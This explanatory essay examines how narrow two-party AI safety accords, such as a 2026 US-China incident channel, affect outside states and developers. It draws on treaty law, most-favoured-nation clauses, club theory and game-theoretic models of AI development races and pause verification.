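# Precedent effects of two-party AI safety agreements

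## How an agreement between two parties can affect those who did not sign

A narrow accord is an agreement, binding or not, between two parties or a very small group on a matter that affects others. In AI safety, the parties may be two governments or two companies that develop advanced AI models, and the subject may be anything from sharing test results to delaying a training run. An outsider, or third party, is a state or developer that is affected by the accord but is not a party to it. Outsiders sometimes ask for the same terms or to join the accord, and sometimes they want it ended. It is disputed whether such demands weaken an accord or help it spread, and the answer depends partly on what outsiders are entitled to.

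After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They issued separate statements, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments also used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI" (super intelligence) incidents and the Chinese State Council on "AI" incidents. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

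Now suppose that Brazil wants a warning too when an American or Chinese model causes a serious incident. What can it claim?

### The legal starting point

An agreement between two parties almost certainly has no legal effect on those who did not sign it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules for treaties between states. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent.

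The next two articles set different standards of consent for duties and rights. A duty binds an outside state only if the parties intended the treaty to impose it and that state expressly accepts it in writing. The parties must also intend to grant a right, but the law presumes the outside state's assent until there is some sign to the contrary. They can grant the right to one state, a group of states or all states. If Washington and Beijing had agreed in a treaty to warn any country threatened by an incident, Brazil would have a right to the warning without signing anything, subject to any conditions in the treaty. If the treaty had instead required every country to report its own incidents, Brazil would have no duty to report unless it expressly accepted one in writing.

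Under Article 37, the parties cannot take back an outsider's right if they originally intended that doing so would need the outsider's consent. The article also requires the consent of both the parties and the outsider to change a duty the outsider has accepted, unless they had agreed otherwise.

None of this helps Brazil much, because both governments described the channel as bilateral and their statements about it offer nothing to anyone else. It is also doubtful that they made a treaty. The Convention covers written agreements between states under international law, whatever their title and however many documents they consist of. But two press statements in different words are weak evidence that either side meant to bind itself legally to the other, let alone to Brazil.

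A treaty rule can also reach outsiders more slowly, by becoming customary international law, a practice that states generally follow because they regard it as law. Article 38 leaves room for this, but a two-month-old warning channel is nowhere near that status. Lawyers do argue about how far exceptions to the consent rule extend. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the parallel rule for international organisations, reports that most of the drafting debate concerned the rule's consequences and exceptions, with little disagreement about the principle.

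The Convention applies only to treaties between states, so it does not cover agreements between AI companies. Contract law has similar rules, though. If two companies have made only a public pledge, an outsider has even less to rely on.

### How terms travel anyway

An agreement can affect an outsider if one of the parties has already promised that outsider most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment. An MFN clause is a promise to give the other party any better terms later given to someone else. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts proposed rules of international law, set out how these clauses work in its *Draft Articles on Most-Favoured-Nation Clauses* (1978). Under the articles, the state that makes the promise owes the beneficiary treatment "not less favourable" than it extends to a third state, within an agreed sphere of relations.

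Suppose country A has given country B such a promise about AI safety test results. Country A later agrees with country C to exchange test results.

- Unconditional MFN: B gets A's results as soon as C has access to them, and gives nothing.
- Conditional MFN: B gets A's results only once it hands over its own.

(The Commission's version of the conditional form is a little wider. It also allows for "compensation", meaning any other price that A and B have agreed.)

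In this example, A and C have signed the narrow accord and B has not. The Commission uses "third State" to mean C, whose better terms set the standard, whereas in the Vienna Convention a third state is one outside the treaty. B's claim does not break the consent rule, because B relies on its own earlier treaty with A.

The unconditional form of the clause is hard for A and C to avoid by agreement. Under Article 15 of the draft, it applies even if C gave something in return for its access, and under Article 16, it applies even if A and C agreed to keep the exchange between themselves. A may therefore have given up the ability to make the deal exclusive years before C began negotiating. World trade law relies largely on this form of the clause.

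But the clause has limits. Article 7 rules out any general entitlement to MFN treatment, so a country without a clause cannot claim it. Article 9 confines the right to the clause's subject matter, so an MFN clause on tariffs would not give Brazil access to an AI incident channel. B's right also lasts only as long as A gives C the better treatment, so B loses its access when the swap ends.

States never turned the 1978 draft into a treaty. A study group of the International Law Commission took up the subject again in 2009, and the Commission's *Summary Conclusions on the Most-Favoured-Nation clause* (2015) noted that MFN clauses "remain unchanged in character" since the draft. According to the Commission, the General Assembly took note of the study group's report and encouraged people to circulate it, which fell well short of adopting rules. The draft is therefore best read as a guide to how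 these clauses normally work, and two states can always write theirs differently.

If the agreement has no clause covering outsiders, an outsider has to rely on precedent, meaning an earlier agreement that someone cites as a reason for giving or refusing the same terms later. Such a precedent has political force but creates no legal duty. Brazil, for example, could argue that the two governments warn each other because AI incidents cross borders, and that it should be warned too because incidents can also cross its border. Neither government would have to agree, but each would have to answer or accept the bad feeling caused by not answering.

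Governments that did not sign can often quote the parties' own statements to support their requests. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that, two days after the announcement, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an important pathway for "global AI for good and for all" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology. It would be awkward for Beijing if a third government quoted those remarks while asking for warnings. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave outsiders less to quote. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding "between our two systems".

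A precedent can apply more widely than an MFN clause because no clause limits its subject matter. Someone could cite the incident channel in talks about chips, or cite a deal between companies in talks between governments. A precedent is also easier to resist than an MFN clause. If Brazil asked for the same warnings as China, Washington could reply that it warns Beijing because China builds some of the world's most capable models and Brazil does not. An argument from precedent loses most of its force if the comparison is poor, whereas an unconditional MFN clause applies whether or not the two countries are alike, unless it contains an exception. Precedent can also work against outsiders. If the two governments turned Brazil down, they could cite that refusal to the next applicant.

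### Four reactions to a narrow accord

People often group at least four different reactions under "pressure from third parties", though one of them comes from the signatories.

An **equal-terms demand** is an outsider's claim to the benefits or exemptions that a party to an agreement received. For example, two governments might agree to accept each other's safety tests, so that a model tested in one country can be sold in the other without a second test. A third government might then ask for the same exemption for its own developers without offering to run tests of the same standard.

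A **demand to join** is a demand to become a party to the agreement, with the duties as well as the benefits. For example, two developers might send each other confidential reports whenever a model behaves dangerously in testing, and a third might offer its own reports and ask to take part. Joining an existing agreement under rules that the agreement sets is formally called accession. For treaties, Article 15 of the United Nations convention allows accession if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed to it, or if all the parties agree to it afterwards. Either party to a two-party treaty with no arrangement for newcomers can therefore keep an applicant out.

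In a **demand to bind outsiders**, a party says it will keep its own limits only if a named outsider accepts limits too. For example, two developers agree to put off training larger models for six months, but in the second month one of them announces that it will resume unless a third company stops as well. The worry is that the third company will be a free rider, benefiting from whatever safety the delay provides while using the six months to catch up. Because the third company never consented to the agreement, the party making the demand cannot legally compel it to stop. The party can threaten to leave the agreement, but that threat affects its partner as much as the outsider.

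The last reaction is an **objection to the accord's existence**. Two governments decide between themselves which models are too dangerous to export. Countries that import models reply that the two governments have no right to make that decision, and call on them to scrap the accord.

A concession that meets one of these four demands may not meet another. A seat with full duties is no use to a government that wanted an exemption, and better terms will not satisfy someone who thinks the accord is illegitimate. The concessions also affect the accord differently. Granting equal terms without duties creates a free rider, while admitting a new member on full terms adds restraint but means one more party must sign every later change. A demand to bind outsiders is probably the most dangerous of the four for a small accord, because it makes the accord's survival depend on a company or state that never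 agreed to anything.

In practice the categories overlap. A government may ask for a seat mainly to get the exemption that comes with it, and a speaker who objects on principle may be starting to negotiate. The most useful question is what the speaker would accept as a settlement.

### What counts as unravelling, and who caused it

An accord unravels when outsiders at least partly cause it to weaken, whether its terms are diluted, it lapses, or a party withdraws or refuses to renew it. An accord does not unravel just because a third country joins, unless the parties dilute the terms by loosening their limits to bring that country in.

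The difficult part of the definition is "caused". If one of the two developers in the six-month delay started training again in the fourth month, outsiders could see that it had stopped waiting but not why. Its partner may have been cheating, a new chief executive who never liked the deal may have taken over, or the third company's refusal to stop may have persuaded it that waiting was pointless.

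Outsiders helped end or weaken the accord if it would probably have lasted longer, or kept stricter terms, had they acted differently. Nobody can observe that counterfactual directly, so any argument for it has to rely on several kinds of evidence.

Timing is the first and easiest thing to check. The outsider's demand or action must come before the weakening, and before the party began to prepare for it. If the company had ordered the computing power in month one, a complaint in month three explains little. There should also be evidence of the outsider's influence on the decision itself, such as minutes, letters, or a concession that closely matches the demand. Rival explanations have their own evidence. Cheating tends to produce inspection findings or accusations between the partners, and it would have damaged the accord even without an outsider. A change of leadership tends to bring down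 other commitments at the same time, including ones in which the outsider had no interest. If similar accords survived similar changes of leadership when no outsider was pressing, the outsider looks more important.

The reasons governments give in public for leaving an agreement are not fully reliable. The Vienna Convention lists a partner's breach and a fundamental change of circumstances among the grounds for ending or suspending a treaty, but not an outsider's demand, so a government that gives in to an outsider has a motive to accuse its partner of cheating. A government that has tired of a deal has a motive to blame a foreign free rider, which is easier than admitting that it changed its mind. The definition requires only that the outsider be a partial cause because causes can also combine, as when a new government leaves because it takes the outsider more seriously than the old one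 did.

A precedent effect occurs only if someone uses the agreement as an argument. An outsider can cause an agreement to collapse without this happening. If the third company in the example kept training and never mentioned the agreement, its rivals abandoned it because of competition.

The US-China channel shows how many possible causes there can be when a two-party channel stops operating. In November 2026, days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen, Washington moved to tighten limits on China's access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China's account of the meeting nevertheless promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A trade truce was due to expire in January. If the channel stopped operating around that deadline, the chip dispute would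 be the obvious explanation, and showing that a complaint from Brazil had played any part would require good documentary evidence.

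## The view that a narrow accord invites pressure that breaks it

Pessimists about narrow accords expect outsiders to gradually weaken them. When two AI developers hold back for safety, everyone else gets some of the benefit without holding back, but the two lose customers and fall behind technically to competitors that kept going. They then have to offer concessions to bring an outsider in or to stop each other from leaving, and each concession becomes the least that the next party will accept. Eventually they have nothing left to offer, or the limits become too loose to matter.

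### An example with three developers

Suppose that developers A, B and C are equally advanced, and that each can either restrain itself or carry on as before.

- Each developer's restraint makes all three safer, which is worth 3 to each of them.
- Restraint costs the developer that practises it 5.
- A restrained developer also loses 2 to each rival that carries on, and the rival gains that 2.

| Who restrains itself | A gets | B gets | C gets |
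|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | −6 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If A and B sign an accord and C stays out, A and B each get 3 + 3 − 5 − 2 = −1, which is less than they would get by doing nothing. C gets 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, which is more than the 4 it would get by joining. C will therefore join only if something reduces its payoff from staying out by more than 6, such as a fine or customers refusing to buy from it.

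Most of the damage comes from the competitive loss. Without it, A and B would each get 6 − 5 = +1, and C would get 6. C would still be a free rider, but the accord would leave A and B better off. It would also take less to bring C in, because C would give up only 2 by joining.

A and B could demand that outsiders be bound and tell C that they will quit unless it joins. The threat is believable, since each of them gets 0 by quitting and −1 by continuing without C. If C believes the threat, it should join, because it gets 4 by joining and 0 if the accord collapses. But C gets 10 if it holds out and A and B continue anyway, so if it thinks the chance of that is more than 40 percent, its expected payoff is higher from holding out (0.4 × 10 = 4). If C holds out and A and B then quit, the accord ends.

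Or A and B could pay C to join. C needs 10, so A and B must each give up 3 of their 4, which leaves them with 1 each. That is still better than nothing. But B may then ask for the same deal, since C is receiving 6 for doing exactly what B does. The three developers produce only 12 between them, so if B and C both got 10, A would be left with −8. The concession to C is workable only if nobody can use it as a precedent.

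The claim that one concession leads to another has the least formal support of any part of the argument. People mostly defend it with historical examples, such as nuclear supply deals in which buyers cited their neighbours' terms. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, describes how terms loosened under pressure in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. In the protocol, 38 states accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions, but before it took effect, the United States had pulled out and several participants had won concessions on their original targets. This doesn't by itself show that one country's concession determined what the next country demanded.

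### Why stable agreements tend to be small

Economists have studied free riding on agreements most closely in the case of pollution. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so a treaty lasts only if it suits the countries concerned. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out two tests that follow from this. An agreement is internally stable if no member can do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider can do better by joining.

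Barrett worked through a numerical example in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources* (1995), a report for the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency. Ten identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Country *i* gets a net benefit of *wQ* − *cq*²/2, where *Q* is the total cut by all countries, *q* is the amount cut by country *i*, and *w* and *c* are positive constants. Every country benefits equally from each unit cut anywhere, but bears only the cost of its own cuts, which rises with the square of the amount cut.

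A country acting alone cuts *w*/*c*. Each member of an agreement among *k* countries also counts the benefit to the other members, so it cuts *k* times as much as it would alone. With *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25, the payoffs are as follows.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
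| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If two countries have an agreement, a third gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it doesn't join. The agreement stops at three members and achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain.

In the formula, when a country joins *k* existing members, they all cut more, and the newcomer's benefit rises by 2*k* (in units of *w*²/*c*). But the newcomer has to cut *k* + 1 times as much as before, so its cost rises by (*k*² + 2*k*)/2. The two increases are equal when *k* is 2, and the increase in cost is greater for any larger *k*.

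Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, Barrett found stable groups of every size, from no countries to all of them. But in this type of model, many countries signed only when full cooperation would have added very little.

He found something similar in a second model, in which countries meet repeatedly and can punish a defector by cutting less themselves. Punishing also hurts the countries that do it, so they are tempted to forgive the defector and start again. A country thinking of defecting knows this, so only punishments the others would want to carry out can deter it. The FAO report includes simulations of rich countries paying poorer ones to conserve wildlife. In one case, up to 71 countries could sustain full cooperation, but the total gain for a group of 20 would have been only 0.02. In another case, the gain was 1,823, but no more than three countries could sustain full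 cooperation.

These results support the pessimists less than they may seem to. Outsiders do better than members, but each of the three members still gets 4,600, compared with 3,800 without an agreement, and none gains by leaving. Barrett's agreement stays small but holds, because his countries do not compete with each other. The outsiders cut the same amount whatever the members do, and they take nothing from the members. The model also makes small numbers look like an advantage, since all three countries sign if only three share the problem.

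Applying the theory to companies is also risky. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, warned against it because courts can enforce a contract between firms where their cooperation is legal. A contract would help A hold B to its promise, but it would do nothing about companies that never join, which Finus distinguishes from breaking an agreement.

The parties can sometimes penalize those that stay out. Barrett's example is the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricts trade between parties and non-parties. Nearly every country has joined. He did not think other negotiators could simply copy it, because a threat to punish outsiders is credible only if the payoffs make it worth carrying out.

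### Two models of AI developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds the competition that Barrett's model lacks. In its model, three AI labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to research into stronger models. They are in a "takeoff period", from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out all three. If they survive, each lab keeps its own business, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business. A lab with a year's lead has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning the prize.

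Gan assumes a baseline scenario in which racing labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan took the length and the risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model so that the labs would choose 50 percent.

| Who slows down | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
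|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at all three labs | 75% |
| One lab | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 0.06% at all three labs | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would. The proportion is similar for milder restraint, where a lab that goes down to 10 percent research achieves 30 percent of the reduction that a common limit of 10 percent would.

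The rivals slow down somewhat because, with one competitor almost unable to win, each already has a nearly even chance of the prize and gains less from extra speed. If the prize were smaller, they might speed up instead. Gan's payoff formula implies that the restrained lab's chance of the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty, and that its expected payoff is about a fifth lower than in the race, even though a catastrophe is now less likely. Each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles.

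In the model, competition for the prize explains 65 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, averaged over two methods of calculation. The rest comes from free riding, as each lab ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. If the starting risk is 25 percent, competition's share falls to 44 percent. If it is below about 12 percent, the model no longer fits the assumed race, because labs would use more than half their computing power for research even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, so people who accept those figures should not put much weight on the exact numbers.

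Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety improves at a steady speed *g*, slower than racing. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at the lower rate β as its rival's rises.

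What happens depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single rate, the effective hazard.

- **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Two firms that are level with safety will not keep pace with it for good.
- **Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α:** racing and pacing are both equilibria, so a lot depends on what each firm expects the other to do.
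- **Above (1 − *g*)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that are level with safety would both prefer to pace. But if its rival races throughout, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by continuing to race. The difference is small, but enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

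Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can hide new models for a while, one can speed up and build a lasting lead before the other finds out. In the middle range, pacing may then hold only if this detection delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with employee-like access inside a developer, could shorten the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no third firm, so it cannot show how an outsider would affect the agreement. This is a serious gap because the danger in the model depends only on whichever firm is ahead. If a third firm kept racing and took the lead, the danger would grow just as fast whether or not the other two held back, so holding back would reduce their profit without making anyone safer. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the danger, so restraint by one or two labs removes some of it even if another keeps racing.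 Gan's model seems closer to reality if the main worry is an accident that could happen at any advanced lab. If the main worry is what the single most capable system might do, Fudenberg and Koh's is closer, and the pessimists have a better case.

### When the parties gain anyway

The best reply to the pessimists is that their conclusion depends on the payoffs. In the three-developer example, making each developer's restraint worth 4 to everyone instead of 3 is enough to reverse it. A and B then each get 8 − 5 − 2 = +1 from an accord without C. C does even better than before, with 12, but A and B no longer need C to join for the accord to benefit them. The accord could still break for a reason that C did not cause. A and B would each gain by leaving if the other stayed, so the accord lasts only while each expects the other to quit in response.

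Gan's figures may describe an accord of this kind. The paper compares restraint by one lab with restraint by all three, but its formulas also allow an estimate for two. If two labs drop to 0.06 percent research and the third stays at 50 percent, the risk falls from 75 to about 40 percent. Each restrained lab gives up nearly all its chance of the prize but still comes out slightly better off than in the race, because it is much more likely to survive. The third lab gets more than four times what it got in the race. The estimate is rough because the third lab would probably change its speed in response, but it shows that an outsider can gain a lot from an accord that is still worth keeping for the parties.

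Some restraint benefits a developer even when it acts alone. If A's restraint mainly prevents a disaster at A, it might be worth 10 to A. Then A gets 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 by holding back while both rivals carry on, so C's refusal to join gives A no reason to stop holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find something similar when the effective hazard is above their upper boundary. A leading firm then gains by pacing briefly even if its rival always races, because a short period without risk is worth more than the part of its lead that it loses.

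Outside pressure is therefore likely to strain a pacing agreement most. In such an agreement, developers slow the growth of their models' capabilities while safety work catches up, so they give up what they compete over. A developer with a large lead can accept this more easily, and in February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic stopped promising to pause in cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor. An agreement to protect models from theft, or to warn each other about dangerous behaviour, weakens the parties' competitive position much less.

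It is less clear how much safety such modest agreements can provide. In *Part III* of a report on AI chips that could prove how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that most real-world policy goals will need some assurance that all relevant actors follow the same norms. They allow for narrower aims, such as ensuring that particular actors do not use particular chips for dangerous development. Two parties can achieve an aim like that by themselves. If Aarne and Petrie are right about most goals, the agreements that are easiest to keep without outsiders will often do less about the largest risks.

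## The view that a narrow accord is the start of a wider one

Optimists about narrow accords agree that two parties can rarely remove a large risk alone, but they see the two-party stage as temporary. They argue that a few states or developers create most of the danger, so those few should start, and that two parties can settle terms that nearly two hundred might debate for a decade. The founders would then make joining more attractive than staying out. In the three-developer example, C joins if its payoff as an outsider falls by more than 6, and optimists want the founders to bring about that drop. Trade economists describe a related domino effect, in which each country that joins a trade bloc increases what the remaining countries lose by staying out.

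### The club argument

The best-known formal version comes from the economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*. By a club he means a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something useful to all of them, and gain enough from it to pay dues and keep the rules. He gives four conditions for success:

- There is a benefit that members can share.
- Each member is better off for belonging, even after paying its dues.
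- Members can exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves.
- Nobody wants to leave.

Climate policy struggles to meet the third condition, because a country that cuts no emissions still benefits from other countries' cuts. Members therefore have to withhold some other benefit from non-members.

Nordhaus's model starts with what countries do when each acts alone. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide and ten equal countries share the damage, each bears $10 and so prices its own emissions at $10 a ton, although $100 would be best for the ten together. In general, country *i* chooses a price of θᵢγ, where γ is the worldwide damage per ton and θᵢ is the country's share of world output. The average price, weighted by output, is γ times the sum of the squared shares. For real countries that sum is about 12 percent, so the average price without coordination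 is about 12 percent of the efficient price.

If two of the ten countries cooperate, each counts the other's damage as well as its own, so they raise their price to $20 and both gain. A third country would exactly break even by joining, as in Barrett's ten-country example, which has payoffs of the same form. Barrett assumed that the third country joins, but Nordhaus assumes that it stays out, so his ten countries end up in five separate pairs, each with a price of $20, a fifth of the efficient level.

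Nordhaus reports that studies of climate agreements almost always find coalitions that are either small or shallow, a pattern he calls the small coalition paradox. This counts against the view that a narrow accord will grow by itself.

Nordhaus's proposed club differs from these coalitions in two ways. It has a fixed target carbon price, such as $25 a ton, which each country can meet with a tax, tradable permits or a mixture. Its members also charge a uniform percentage tariff on imports from every country that stays out. Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it comes from a different relationship, trade. In Barrett's repeated model, countries could punish a defector only by cutting their own emissions less.

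Without the penalty, the only stable coalitions achieve very little, but Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff produces high participation as long as the target carbon price is no more than $50 a ton.

His formulas suggest why there is a limit. Leaving the tariff aside, a country's net loss from joining is proportional to the square of the gap between the club's price and the price the country would choose alone. For a country that would choose $10, joining at $50 costs about seven times as much as joining at $25, and joining at $100 costs 36 times as much. The tariff it avoids by joining does not rise with the target price, so a club with a higher target price needs to set a higher tariff.

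Nordhaus, whom some people cite in favour of starting small, recommends a "top-down" club, in which the designers choose terms that will attract many countries and each country then decides whether to join. A "bottom-up" coalition instead starts with a few countries doing what suits them, and grows or shrinks from there. Two founders could still design a club, but they would have to plan for the outsiders from the beginning. Nordhaus also describes the club as an idealised blueprint. He assumes that governments simply maximise national economic welfare, whereas real governments may retaliate against a tariff out of anger.

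### The climate announcement of November 2014

Optimists often point to 12 November 2014, the year before the Paris Agreement, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced national climate targets together in Beijing. According to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, the two countries produced over a third of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

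- The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025.
- China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and about 20 percent of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then.

China had never before agreed to a peak in its carbon emissions. World Bank president Jim Yong Kim said in a statement the same day that the two leaders had shown they would lead the fight against climate change (World Bank, 2014). The World Resources Institute urged a "race to the top" in its *WRI Response to US-China Climate Announcement* (2014).

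Other countries did follow, with more than 180 submitting pledges by the end of the Paris conference in December 2015 and nearly every country later joining the agreement. But most of them would probably have pledged something anyway. Governments had decided in 2011 to conclude a new climate agreement by 2015, and the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) refers to the coming Paris conference. The European Union had settled its own 2030 target in October 2014, about three weeks before the Beijing announcement, so at least that target cannot have been a response to it.

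There is better evidence that the two countries influenced the wording. Their statement took the old principle that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities" and added "in light of different national circumstances". Almost the same phrase appears in the Paris Agreement. AMWA, an association of American water utilities, read the reference to differentiated responsibilities as acknowledging China's wish that the next agreement not treat developing countries like rich ones. So the two countries probably helped decide how the wider agreement would divide its duties. Showing that they also increased the number or size of the pledges would require something like cabinet papers recording that a third government raised its target because of the announcement.

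Paris was not a club in Nordhaus's sense either. Each country chose its own target, and the agreement imposed no tariff on those that stayed out. Nordhaus had already blamed the Kyoto Protocol's failure on a lack of penalties. In a lecture reported by IIASA (2014), a research institute in Austria, he said that countries left once cutting emissions became costly, and that "There were no penalties for dropping out." In Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), he said that both Kyoto and Paris relied on voluntary arrangements that encourage free riding.

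*Climate Clubs* discussed the Beijing announcement before the Paris conference. It suggested that the announcement might be an example of a small bottom-up coalition, and argued that such coalitions generally should not be expected to grow into one that includes every country and cuts emissions efficiently. Near-universal membership of the Paris Agreement does not refute this argument, because joining committed a country only to a target it chose itself. The episode is therefore a reasonable precedent for AI agreements that require little of new members, such as a promise to publish safety plans, but a weak one for limits on training, where new members would have to accept the limit the founders had set.

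### A coalition that withholds chips

The most detailed AI proposal of this kind does include a penalty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it is safe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards such AI as a likely cause of human extinction. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty.

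They think the United States and China have to lead because most frontier development takes place there, but that the two cannot succeed alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and would need approval for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some models released in 2025 already exceeded 10²⁴. Owners would also have to use a monitored facility for any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth roughly $500,000 in 2025.

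Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join, partly because of American and Chinese influence and partly because governments will come to understand the danger. They also offer benefits, including security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and mention economic sanctions for cases where these are not enough. Under the draft, members and non-members would get very different treatment:

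| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Normally approved, then tracked | Normally refused |
| Buying equipment to make AI chips | Only if the founders' council agrees | Normally refused |
| Buying other advanced chips | No restriction | Only with authorisation |
| Renting monitored chips in member states | Allowed | Allowed, though members could ban it |

The third row covers chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in modern phones. A country that stayed out could therefore lose much more than its AI industry.

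The draft is partly a club, but it goes further than any club tariff because it also seeks to bind outsiders by force. If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres as a last resort. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, and say that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

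Chips meet Nordhaus's third condition better than a stable climate does, because sellers can refuse to supply them. The supply chain is also narrow. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. But neither company is based in the United States or mainland China, so the founders would need help from places that had not yet joined to withhold chips effectively. A chip restricted to permitted uses is also worth less than an unrestricted one. A country that already had enough chips for a dangerous training run would give up that option by joining, and the option might matter more to it than future supplies.

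Scher and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical, gradual route to the treaty, though they do not recommend that route. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI. They would then set up secure communication channels, give each other confidential annual reports on high-consequence systems, and announce large training runs in advance. Other countries could start making similar disclosures on standard forms. In the next stage, the two countries would lead negotiations on the full set of limits and test ways to check how each other's chips are used, so that they could confirm compliance later. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles an early step on this route. Other states copied the superpowers' crisis hotlines, but a channel is much easier to copy than a ban on training.

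### Plan A and the time limit on a pause

A two-party pause can attract other parties only if its two founders keep it going. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) used Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, to test whether they could. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 at the level of the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, both sides declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities.

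The test compares the burden of monitoring enough to deter secret progress with what each country gains from the pause. If the burden exceeds the gain for either country, the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because at first 81 percent of its progress comes from what the leader has already discovered, and it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, before subtracting the cost of monitoring, and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, but only 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent (0.7 ÷ 2.2).

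Finding a secret project before it catches up is easy at first but gets harder. Computing power doubles every six months even while both sides obey the agreement, so a secret project launched later catches up sooner, and inspectors have less time to find it.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1.00 |
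| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1.00 |

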